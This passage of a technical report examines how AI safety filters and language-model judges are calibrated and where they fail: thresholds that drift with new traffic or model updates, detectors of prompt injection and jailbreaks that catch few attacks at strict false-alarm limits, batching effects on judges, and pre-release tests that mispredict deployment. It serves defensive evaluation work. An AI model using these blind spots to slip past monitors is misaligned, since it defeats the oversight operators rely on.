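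Each threshold was set on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The thresholds were then applied to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages to chatbots. On each collection, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% limit. MTK, the detector studied most closely, had a false-alarm rate between 11.6% and 27.2% on ToxicChat.

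Refitting the thresholds on about 1,000 real prompts from ToxicChat brought the realised rates close to the budget but lowered detection. The table shows the results for Llama 2, with detection averaged over twelve attack families.

| Detector | False-positive rate on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, refitted at 5% | Attacks caught, refitted at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
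| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

MTK's detection rate of 96.5% therefore came with nearly five times the false alarms the operator had budgeted for. Tehabsim and colleagues report only refitted thresholds for the 1% budget. With these, the four internal detectors had actual false-alarm rates of 0.4% to 2.0% across the four models and caught between 0.8% and 41.6% of attacks.

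With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise a realised rate to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher. MTK's threshold also gave a lower rate when it was set on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts than when it was set on Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Thresholds carried over better between the two collections of real prompts than from Dolly to either of them.

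Part of the explanation for MTK and the linear probe is that the harmless examples used to build these detectors also included Dolly prompts. The calibration prompts were different ones, but they resembled those examples, so they scored lower than real users' prompts and made the threshold too low. A developer who builds and calibrates a detector with prompts from the same source should expect this problem.

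A threshold that raises no false alarms in calibration can also fail on new traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity check for AI agents, using a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. That result would have been unlikely if the true false-alarm rate had been above about 1.6%. But on new request templates and source formats, the check flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). For the first model, raising the threshold to this level had also cut the real problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

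Developers can check for this weakness before release by testing on a different kind of traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers tested detectors of cyber misuse. The harmless prompts chosen as likely to cause false alarms were unrelated to coding in the validation set but all about coding in the test set.

### Good ranking with poor detection

Some detectors perform badly under a strict limit on false positives even when the threshold is right for the traffic. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. They tested the detectors on three collections of prompts from other sources, measuring AUROC and the share of attacks caught at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on each.

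In one collection, the harmless prompts contained wording typical of attacks. On this collection, a simple model based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 23% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, 54% at 5% and 75% at 10%. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, had a lower AUROC (0.88) but caught 35% at the 1% rate. The collection has only 339 harmless prompts and DeBERTa's results varied widely between training runs, so it is uncertain which detector is better.

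The largest collection, with 1,993 harmless prompts, gives more reliable figures. DeBERTa and a similar model, RoBERTa, had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.84, and each caught about 10% of attacks at the 1% limit. A detector that combined several methods had an AUROC of 0.77 and caught none.

AUROC hides this because it equals the detection rate averaged over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average. Consider two imaginary detectors:

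- One catches nothing until the false-positive rate reaches 5%, then catches everything.
- The other catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms, and its detection rate then rises in a straight line to 100% as the false-positive rate goes from 0% to 100%.

Both have an AUROC of 0.95. With a budget of 1%, the first is useless and the second catches about 90% of attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a real case close to the first kind. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, MTK's AUROC was 0.94. It caught 11% of these attacks when the realised false-positive rate was 5.4%, and all of them when it was 7.6%. On a curve this steep, a small error in the threshold can make the filter miss most of a family of attacks.

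Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration is largely to blame for weak detection at strict limits, though they did not measure it. That explanation doesn't fit their figures, which they read from each test set's own curve. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, and rescaling doesn't change that order. These detectors can't separate the highest-scoring harmless prompts from attacks, and correcting a carried-over threshold would not fix that. A threshold set on different traffic would also miss the 1% budget.

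### A hospital alarm during COVID-19

The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial system that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the system's alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. It kept the alert threshold fixed at a score of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

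| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

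Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and that the sicker mix of patients who remained can explain the higher share with alerts. But the absence of healthier patients can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest of the increase must come from patients who were sicker than before, or whom the model scored as sicker.

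The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown how many of the extra alerts were false. Many of the new patients were seriously ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate alert could prompt the wrong treatment. An alarm can become unworkable when it produces more alerts than the staff and procedures behind it can handle, even if its false-positive rate has not changed.

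Later studies found that the model's performance also depends on where hospitals use it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, using Epic's recommended threshold of 6. For sepsis within six hours, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a precision of 7.6%. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version at four health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but precision was low and performance varied considerably between institutions. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients.

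### Recalibrating after a change

The most direct way to fix an outdated threshold is to recalibrate it on current harmless traffic. An operator may need to do this even when the traffic hasn't changed, because many filters use the internal states of a language model, which its developer regularly updates.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to allow 1% false positives on one version of a model and measured the false-positive rate on the next. The rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons that used the same prompts before and after the update, and it fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the comparison where the rate fell by more than half, the probe's detection of harmful prompts dropped from 74% to 37%. AUROC, which measures only how well the probe ranks prompts,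 changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison, so an operator who checked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

Rescoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold brought the average rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in the nine comparisons that tested this. The operator has to keep the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used to reset the threshold, and storing users' messages reduces their privacy. Individual thresholds also vary much more than these averages. By Berlin's rule, a threshold set once on 1,000 prompts could have a true rate from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

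Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. In the comparison with the largest rise, the filter with the frozen threshold caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 79% after it. After the reset, it caught 35%.

Changing the threshold can also disrupt other software that relies on the filter's scores. Berlin's solution is to convert the raw scores at each release so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. A converted score of 0.5, for example, corresponds to a rate of 0.1%. On a public dataset of card payments, the realised rates were within 2.3% of their targets, for target rates between 0.1% and 10%. Berlin fitted and tested the conversion on random parts of the same dataset, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on new traffic. The method assumes that harmless traffic changes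 slowly, which is reasonable for an established service but was false for the move from Dolly to real users.

### Separate thresholds and better records

A single threshold for several kinds of traffic can meet its budget on average and miss it for each kind. Suppose that 80% of a filter's traffic is chat, with a false-positive rate of 0.25%, and 20% is coding requests, with a rate of 4%. The overall rate is

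0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 4% = 1%

If the mix reverses, the overall rate rises to 3.25%. If each of the two sources has its own threshold, set to give a 1% rate on that source, the overall rate stays at 1% whatever the mix.

Evidence from another kind of detector supports setting thresholds by source. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors in a model by measuring how often the model accepts proposed next tokens. Normal acceptance rates are high for structured tasks, but lower and more varied for summaries. The backdoor signal was detectable in all four kinds of text tested, with an AUROC of 0.87 for news summaries, the hardest kind, but the right threshold differed between them. The paper recommends keeping one detector and calibrating its threshold on representative traffic.

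Separate thresholds require more calibration data. With a 1% false-alarm target, ten sources would need 64,000 harmless messages in total to keep each rate within a quarter of the target. Separate thresholds also change which attacks get through. In the example, lowering the false-alarm rate on coding requests from 4% to 1% requires a higher threshold, so the filter will catch fewer attacks in those requests. If attacks there do more damage, the operator may prefer to accept more false alarms from that source.

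Operators should record the threshold and the versions of the filter and model with every decision. Otherwise, if alarms suddenly fall, the log won't show whether attacks became rarer or someone raised the threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a similar rule for automated code checks, tying each verdict to the version of the code, the version of the checker and the environment in which it ran. Saving the raw score as well adds little overhead and lets operators test a new threshold on old traffic before adopting it.

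### When recalibration hides a rise in harm

Frequent recalibration can make a real increase in harmful messages look normal. The risk is greatest when an operator recalibrates on unlabelled live traffic and assumes that nearly all of it is harmless.

Suppose an operator resets the threshold every week so that the filter flags 1% of all messages. This works well when 0.1% of messages are harmful, because few of the flagged messages are harmful and the false-positive rate is close to 1%. If the harmful share rises to 2%, 2,000 of every 100,000 messages are harmful, but the filter still flags only 1,000. At least half of the harmful messages now get through, however well the filter ranks them. The number of alarms stays the same, so a change detector that monitors it won't detect the rise in harmful messages.

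Shire and Kim measured this effect. After a model update, they set the threshold so that the filter flagged the same share of unlabelled traffic as before. This kept the false-positive rate near its target when the harmful share of traffic stayed at 1%. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the filter caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, and at 25% it caught 4% to 7%. When they instead set the threshold on harmless prompts alone, the filter caught 35% to 72% at the 5% share.

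Unlabelled traffic is therefore a safe basis for a threshold only while the harmful share is far below the budget. An operator needs labels to confirm that, but only a small number. In a sample of 6,400 messages with a 1% budget, the threshold should be at about the 64th-highest harmless score. A reviewer can find it by labelling messages from the highest score down until 64 are harmless, leaving thousands unlabelled. The number of harmful messages found along the way also indicates whether harm has increased.

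These few labels have to be accurate. With a sample of 1,000 and a 1% budget, ten high-scoring harmful messages mislabeled as harmless can push the threshold above the score of every truly harmless message. When Shire and Kim put the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts into such a sample, the resulting threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Operators can also keep counting how many messages exceed the previous threshold, without affecting users. If that count rises while the filter and model stay the same, the traffic has changed, and someone should read a sample of the newly flagged messages before the operator accepts the higher count as the baseline. After a model update, the old threshold no longer means the same thing, so the operator has to reset it on stored harmless prompts before relying on the count again.

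## Judges whose error rates were measured elsewhere

To find out how often a model fails, evaluators usually have a judge label thousands of its outputs and ask people to label a few hundred. The human labels give the judge's error rates, which the evaluators use to correct its count of failures. This works only if the judge has the same error rates on the new outputs. But often the human labels are older, were made on another model's answers, or include far more failures than real use does.

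### From flags to a failure rate

The equation that estimates a base rate from the share of cases a classifier flags also works for a judge. If each failure counts as a positive case and θ is the true failure rate, then

share flagged = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the Rogan-Gladen correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

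Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, measured on a set in which half the cases are failures. The evaluator then uses it on a model that fails 5% of the time. The judge flags 14% of all outputs, of which 4.5 percentage points are real failures and 9.5 are good outputs. Correcting for the judge's error rates gives (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true failure rate.

The evaluator could instead carry over what a flag meant in the labelled set. There, 90% of flagged cases were failures, and so were 10% of unflagged cases. Applied to the new outputs, those figures give

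0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1 = 0.212

or 21%, about four times the true rate. Among the new outputs, only 32% of flagged cases are failures (4.5/14), and fewer than 1% of unflagged ones are.

This does not show up on the labelled set, where the judge flagged exactly half the cases, so its raw count was right and both methods returned 50%. An imperfect judge's raw count is right at only one failure rate, and is too high at lower rates and too low at higher ones.

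A judge's false positives inflate the measured failure rate most, in relative terms, when failures are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform where 0.1% of content breaks the rules. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate overstates the violation rate there by 90%.

### What each method assumes

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of estimating the rate. The table shows their estimates for the example above, where the true rate is 5%.

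| Method | What must hold | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Use the judge's raw count | The judge's two kinds of error cancel out | 14% |
| Use the failure rate in the labelled set | The failure rate is unchanged | 50% |
| Subtract the judge's average error in the labelled set | The average gap between judge and human labels is unchanged | 14% |
| Carry over what a flag meant | The probability of failure, given a flag or no flag, is unchanged | 21% |
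| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged | 5% |

The third method is the basis of a popular technique called prediction-powered inference. It changes nothing here because the judge made equal numbers of two opposite errors in the labelled set, missing failures and flagging good outputs, so its average error was zero.

Only the last method remains valid under a pure label shift. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that varied the rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75% while the true rate in the new data stayed at 50%. The simulated judge had fixed error rates, so the result shows that the method works when error rates stay fixed, but not whether real judges' error rates do.

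Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, ran a similar test in which a real judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose the better chatbot answer in each of 9,999 pairs. Their method, continuous calibration, keeps the judge's numerical score instead of reducing it to a yes or no, and uses labelled examples to learn what outcome each score predicts. The first answer won 51% of the time in the test data, and they varied this share in the labelled set.

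| Labelled set | Rogan-Gladen | Continuous calibration |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wins 30% | Average bias below 0.7 points | 14 points too low |
| Same share as the test data | Typical error of 3.2 points | Typical error of 0.9 points |
| First answer wins 70% | Average bias below 0.7 points | 14 points too high |

When nothing had shifted, continuous calibration was more than three times as accurate as calibration from yes-or-no verdicts. In a separate comparison, also without a shift, on models prompted to be verbose, terse or contrarian, its typical error was 0.4 points, compared with 6.1. Continuous calibration uses more information, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a confident judgment from a marginal one.

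The bias of continuous calibration grew by roughly 0.7 points for each point of difference between the two sets' base rates. If the Rogan-Gladen error stayed near 3.2 points, continuous calibration would no longer be the more accurate method once the rates differed by 4 or 5 points. The bias is this large because the judge was weak. The less informative a score is, the more its learned value depends on the base rate in the labelled set, and if the scores contained no information, the learned value would equal that base rate.

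### Old labels and fresh ones

When both sets come from the same population, the Rogan-Gladen correction is not the most precise choice. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference then has a strictly smaller variance in large samples. A tuned version does better still:

estimate = failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (share flagged among all outputs − share flagged in the labelled sample)

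The second term corrects for a labelled sample that happens to contain unusually many or few flagged cases. The best λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is uninformative, the best λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

Their variance formulas, and a similar one from Lee and colleagues, show how much precision is at stake. Suppose the judge from the main example labels 10,000 outputs, 5% of them failures, and people label 200.

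| Human labels | Method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 old cases, half of them failures | Rogan-Gladen | 3.6 points |
| 200 random new outputs | Rogan-Gladen | 2.7 points |
| 200 random new outputs | Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 points |
| 200 random new outputs | No judge, human labels only | 1.5 points |
| 200 random new outputs | Tuned version | 1.3 points |

An evaluator who can get 200 fresh labels would do better to use those labels alone than to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the judge's count. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, this judge's corrected count beats the same number of human labels only when the failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven current judges on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels at any failure rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so at some failure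 rates on an easier benchmark.

The correction is most useful when fresh labels are unavailable or too slow to obtain, because the old ones can be reused each week. It then helps to choose the mix of old cases carefully. Nearly all the uncertainty in the first row of the table comes from specificity, because 95% of the new outputs are good. Under the rule Lee and colleagues propose, the evaluator would label about 172 good outputs and 28 failures instead of 100 of each, which lowers the standard error from 3.6 to 2.8 points.

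### Weak judges

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and good outputs equally often. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any mistake in the error rates. If the judge's false-positive rate is really 12% instead of the assumed 10%, the estimate in the main example (J = 0.8) rises from 5% to 7.4%. With a J of 0.1, the same error would add 19 percentage points.

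J is also a good basis for choosing a judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that accuracy, precision and several other common measures depend on the share of positive cases, so using them can lead to choosing the wrong judge. At a failure rate of 5%, a judge that never flags anything is 95% accurate, while the judge in the main example is 90% accurate. The paper recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as J.

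A low J is especially dangerous when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

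| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the interval showed no sign of the problem. Measuring the rates separately removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Only the last method identified the better model, and it overstated that model's lead.

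Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. This would have exposed the problem in biology, but it does not always work. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the measured difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

A more direct check is to label a few outputs from each new model (Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200) and test whether the calibrated scores are right on average. In their main experiment, calibration learned on one model carried over to three others but failed for a model instructed to give unhelpful answers, overrating those answers by 31 points. In another test, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 6.5 points. In the main example, 200 fresh labels would show that the carried-over precision is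 wrong, since people would find about 10 failures and it predicts 42.

### An automated check that caught about one defect in five

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check decided whether each test conversation passed. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Pooling the batches gives the check a sensitivity of roughly 18%.

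Suppose such a check reports that 10% of conversations are defective. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives the following true rates:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 18% | Sensitivity 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 45% |
| 99% | 53% | 43% |
| 95% | 38% | 29% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the first three rows and conclude that the true rate would be three to six times the reported one, though they present this multiple only as an order of magnitude. They did not measure specificity, and the last row, calculated with the same formula, shows how much the result depends on it. If the check wrongly fails 10% of good conversations, it would produce a reported rate of 10% even with no defects. In addition, their sensitivity figure counts recurring problems, whereas the formula needs the share of defective conversations that the check marks as failed.

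The formula fails when the check flags nothing. The numerator is then specificity − 1, which can't be positive, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate.

Zero flags would still set an upper limit on the defect rate if the evaluator knew the check's sensitivity. If a check with 20% sensitivity flags none of 100 conversations, a defect rate above about 15% is unlikely. But the sensitivity must apply to the batch being checked, and the carried-over figure evidently did not apply to this one. A check with an independent 20% chance of catching each defect would miss all 23 less than 1% of the time. Only human review could show that the absence of flags gave no information about the defect rate.

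The language model did detect some of these problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and it filed 113 under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no suitable category. None of the notes affected the result, because the check failed only when the assistant crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. A judge's low sensitivity can therefore come from the software around it, and an update to that software can change the sensitivity immediately.

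Sensitivity can also change with the mix of failures, even when the judge and the software stay the same. The check did better on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than on faults that require comparing several turns. A judge that catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second would have an overall sensitivity of 70% if three quarters of failures were of the first kind, but 30% if three quarters were of the second.

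A judge's error rates may also not carry over when evaluators weight the cases differently. For example, a platform may want to know what share of views, rather than posts, involves harmful content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* notes that if widely viewed posts are harder to judge, error rates measured on an unweighted sample of posts will give the wrong correction for that share.

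### How rarity changes human judgment

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that a judge treats a given case the same way whether failures are common or rare, but people often don't. This matters even when the judge is a program, because people supply the labels that evaluators treat as correct.

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the main result, which was that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An evaluator who measured the searchers' sensitivity at 50% and applied it at 1% would understate the number of targets by about a quarter, even if the searchers never raised a false alarm.

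Later studies found this low-prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce it, including slower responses and searching in pairs, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, which have no obvious counterpart in a language model.

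Levari and colleagues found the opposite effect in 2018 and named it prevalence-induced concept change. They showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked which colour each was. For one group, blue dots gradually became rarer, falling to as few as 6%. This group began to call ambiguous dots blue when they would earlier have called them purple. Warning people and paying them to be consistent did not eliminate the change, which also appeared in judgments of faces and of ethics.

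Albrecht and Spektor describe in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* how later work has narrowed the claim. Levari reported in 2022 that the effect shrinks or disappears if the rare category also expands to include more extreme examples. This suggests people judge each case relative to the range they have recently seen. Devine and colleagues found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which a purely statistical account would not predict.

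Whether people get feedback on their answers seems to determine which effect occurs. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, people who received feedback called fewer lesions positive when positives were rare. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and there was a weak tendency in the opposite direction. People who had just completed a low-prevalence block with feedback also remained more reluctant to call lesions positive in the next block. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports a similar role for feedback among people checking identity documents for fakes.

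People who label model outputs rarely receive feedback, so the greater risk may be that their concept of failure widens, rather than that they miss more failures. Widening also distorts the corrected estimate more. Suppose the judge in the main example is a person whose error rates change when failures fall from 50% to 5%. If only sensitivity changes, from 90% to 70%, the corrected estimate is 3.8% instead of 5%. If only the false-positive rate changes, from 10% to 15%, the estimate is 10.9%. The smaller change has the larger effect because the false-positive rate applies to the 95% of outputs that are good.

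Mistakes in the labels used to test a judge can also make its performance appear to depend on prevalence. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) considers a perfect diagnostic model tested against labels that wrongly mark 10% of healthy patients as ill. At a disease prevalence of 10%, there are 9 false positive labels for every 10 true ones, so the perfect model appears to catch only about 53% of cases. If half the patients were ill, the same label error rate would put its measured sensitivity at 91%. An evaluator who sees a judge's sensitivity fall as failures become rare should therefore recheck the labels before attributing the drop to the judge.

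### How earlier cases affect language-model judges

When a language model judges each case in a fresh prompt, its verdict can't depend on the base rate of failures unless the prompt states that rate. But to save money, evaluators often put many cases in one conversation or prompt, where the model can see the other cases and its own verdicts.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) comes closest to testing for a prevalence effect. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes" in some conversations and 90% "no" in others. On average, they shifted the probability of a "no" by about 5 percentage points towards the majority answer. The effect was about twice as large for questions on which the model had been uncertain. Five earlier answers had as much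 influence as 50.

This resembles the low-prevalence effect more than concept change, because a judge that has just passed many good outputs becomes more likely to pass the next one. If the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate in the main example both fell by 5 percentage points, it would flag 9% of outputs, and the corrected failure rate would be negative.

The evidence for this is not strong. About 7% of the answers could not be read as yes or no, and the effect nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about them. The direction of the effect also needs confirming. The paper consistently describes a shift towards the history, but by its own formula, the negative average score it reports would mean a shift away from it.

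Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) cite a 2024 experiment in which Chen and colleagues placed relevant or irrelevant documents before the ones they wanted judged. Documents seemed more relevant after irrelevant ones, a contrast effect closer to what Levari and colleagues saw with the dots. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) tries to reduce this kind of bias by giving the judge a personality in the prompt. Albrecht and Spektor tested a small neural network, not a language model, on sequences in which one category became rare. It recognised only 61% of the cases in the rare category, the reverse of concept change. Nobody has established whether a language-model judge becomes stricter or more lenient as failures become rare, and the answer may depend on the task.

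The effect of grading cases together is clearer. Xie and Alanwar had five small open-weight models grade the same 2,000 items in random batches of 25. For harmful comments and student answers, regrouping the items at random changed 11% to 22% of decisions. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as renaming the items, changed at most about 8%. For star ratings of reviews, an easier task, regrouping changed only 3% to 4% of decisions. With four larger models, it changed 6% to 15% of decisions on comments and student answers.

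Accuracy measures barely registered this. AUROC differed from one-at-a-time grading by at most 0.033, but the share of comments that the models flagged as harmful could change greatly:

| Model | Flagged when graded alone | Flagged in batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 49% | 31% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 59% | 43% |
| GLM-4 9B | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58% | 60% |

Both columns cover the same comments, so the true share of harmful ones did not change. An evaluator who measured Gemma's error rates one comment at a time and then ran it in batches would mistake the 18-point drop for a decrease in harmful comments. With a J of 0.5, correcting for those error rates would double the drop, lowering the estimated share of harmful comments by 36 points.

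The direction of the change depends on the judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model became more lenient when it checked several criteria at once. It marked more of the satisfied criteria as satisfied, but also more of the unsatisfied ones. A 20-billion-parameter model changed much less. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard adjustment for checking criteria together.

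Repeating the grading in different batches doesn't remove the effect of batching. Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict from 15 random batches, and it still differed from the one-at-a-time verdict for 8% to 18% of items. They recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt and caching the shared instructions so the model doesn't reprocess them each time, which recovers most of the savings from batching. If an evaluator has to use batches, the human-labelled cases should be mixed with ordinary traffic in batches of the same size, so that the measured error rates include the effect of the surrounding cases.

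Judging each case in isolation does not protect against a change in the rules. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave safety judges new information about the context of each case, and most kept the same verdict on a large majority of cases. They changed their verdicts more often on cases with unusual wording, about which they had presumably learned less in training. If an operator rewrites its policy and adds the new text to the prompt, such a judge may keep applying something close to the old policy. Its flags will look as steady as before, but its sensitivity and specificity will be different under the new policy, and they will be unknown until people relabel some cases.

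## What pre-release tests assume about real use

Even a judge with accurate, up-to-date error rates can only measure how often a model fails on the outputs the judge is given, and before release those outputs come from tests. A developer that releases a model because it did well in tests is inferring that it will do about as well in use. That inference can be wrong even if every test result is right. Anthropic's pre-release audits, for example, gave no warning of the security incidents described earlier.

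### Four things that have to match

The inference holds if tests and real use are alike in these respects:

- the kinds of task
- how common each kind is
- the tools the model can use
- how often the model thinks it is in a test, if that affects what it does

The frequency of each kind of request matters because developers fill their tests with difficult and hostile requests, which reveal more failures than ordinary ones. Suppose half the requests in a test suite are hostile, compared with 1% in real use. The old model fails on 10% of hostile requests and 0.1% of ordinary ones, while the new model fails on 5% and 0.3%. The new model then has a lower overall failure rate in the test suite (2.65%, compared with 5.05% for the old model) but a higher one in real use (about 0.35%, compared with 0.20%).

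| | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.05% | 0.20% |
| New model | 2.65% | 0.35% |

The new model looks almost twice as safe in the tests but fails about 74% more often in use, where nearly all requests are ordinary. An evaluator who knows the mix of requests in real use can reweight the test results to match, but only if they have a separate failure rate for each kind of request.

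Published safety figures often aren't weighted by how common each category of harm is in real use. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is an average over categories of harm and turns of conversation, so it doesn't predict what share of harmful requests Beam will refuse or redirect in use, where some categories are much more common than others.

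### Replaying real conversations

In July 2026, OpenAI researchers published a method that takes both the tasks and their frequencies from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
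2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add them to the list of known kinds.
4. Measure how common each kind is, using a language-model judge with a fixed prompt. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judges on the new model's real conversations and compare.

One study tested forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use, on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

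The 60 forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates and had a correlation of 0.91 with them on a log scale. That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and any method that ranks them roughly correctly will score well. Even forecasts that were always three times too high would have a correlation of 1.

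OpenAI's usual tests consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a failure had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replay. A release rule of "no worse than the last model on the hard prompts" would therefore have predicted whether users would see more failures little better than chance. The usual tests cover only nine of the 20 kinds of failure, so this comparison rests on at most 27 cases.

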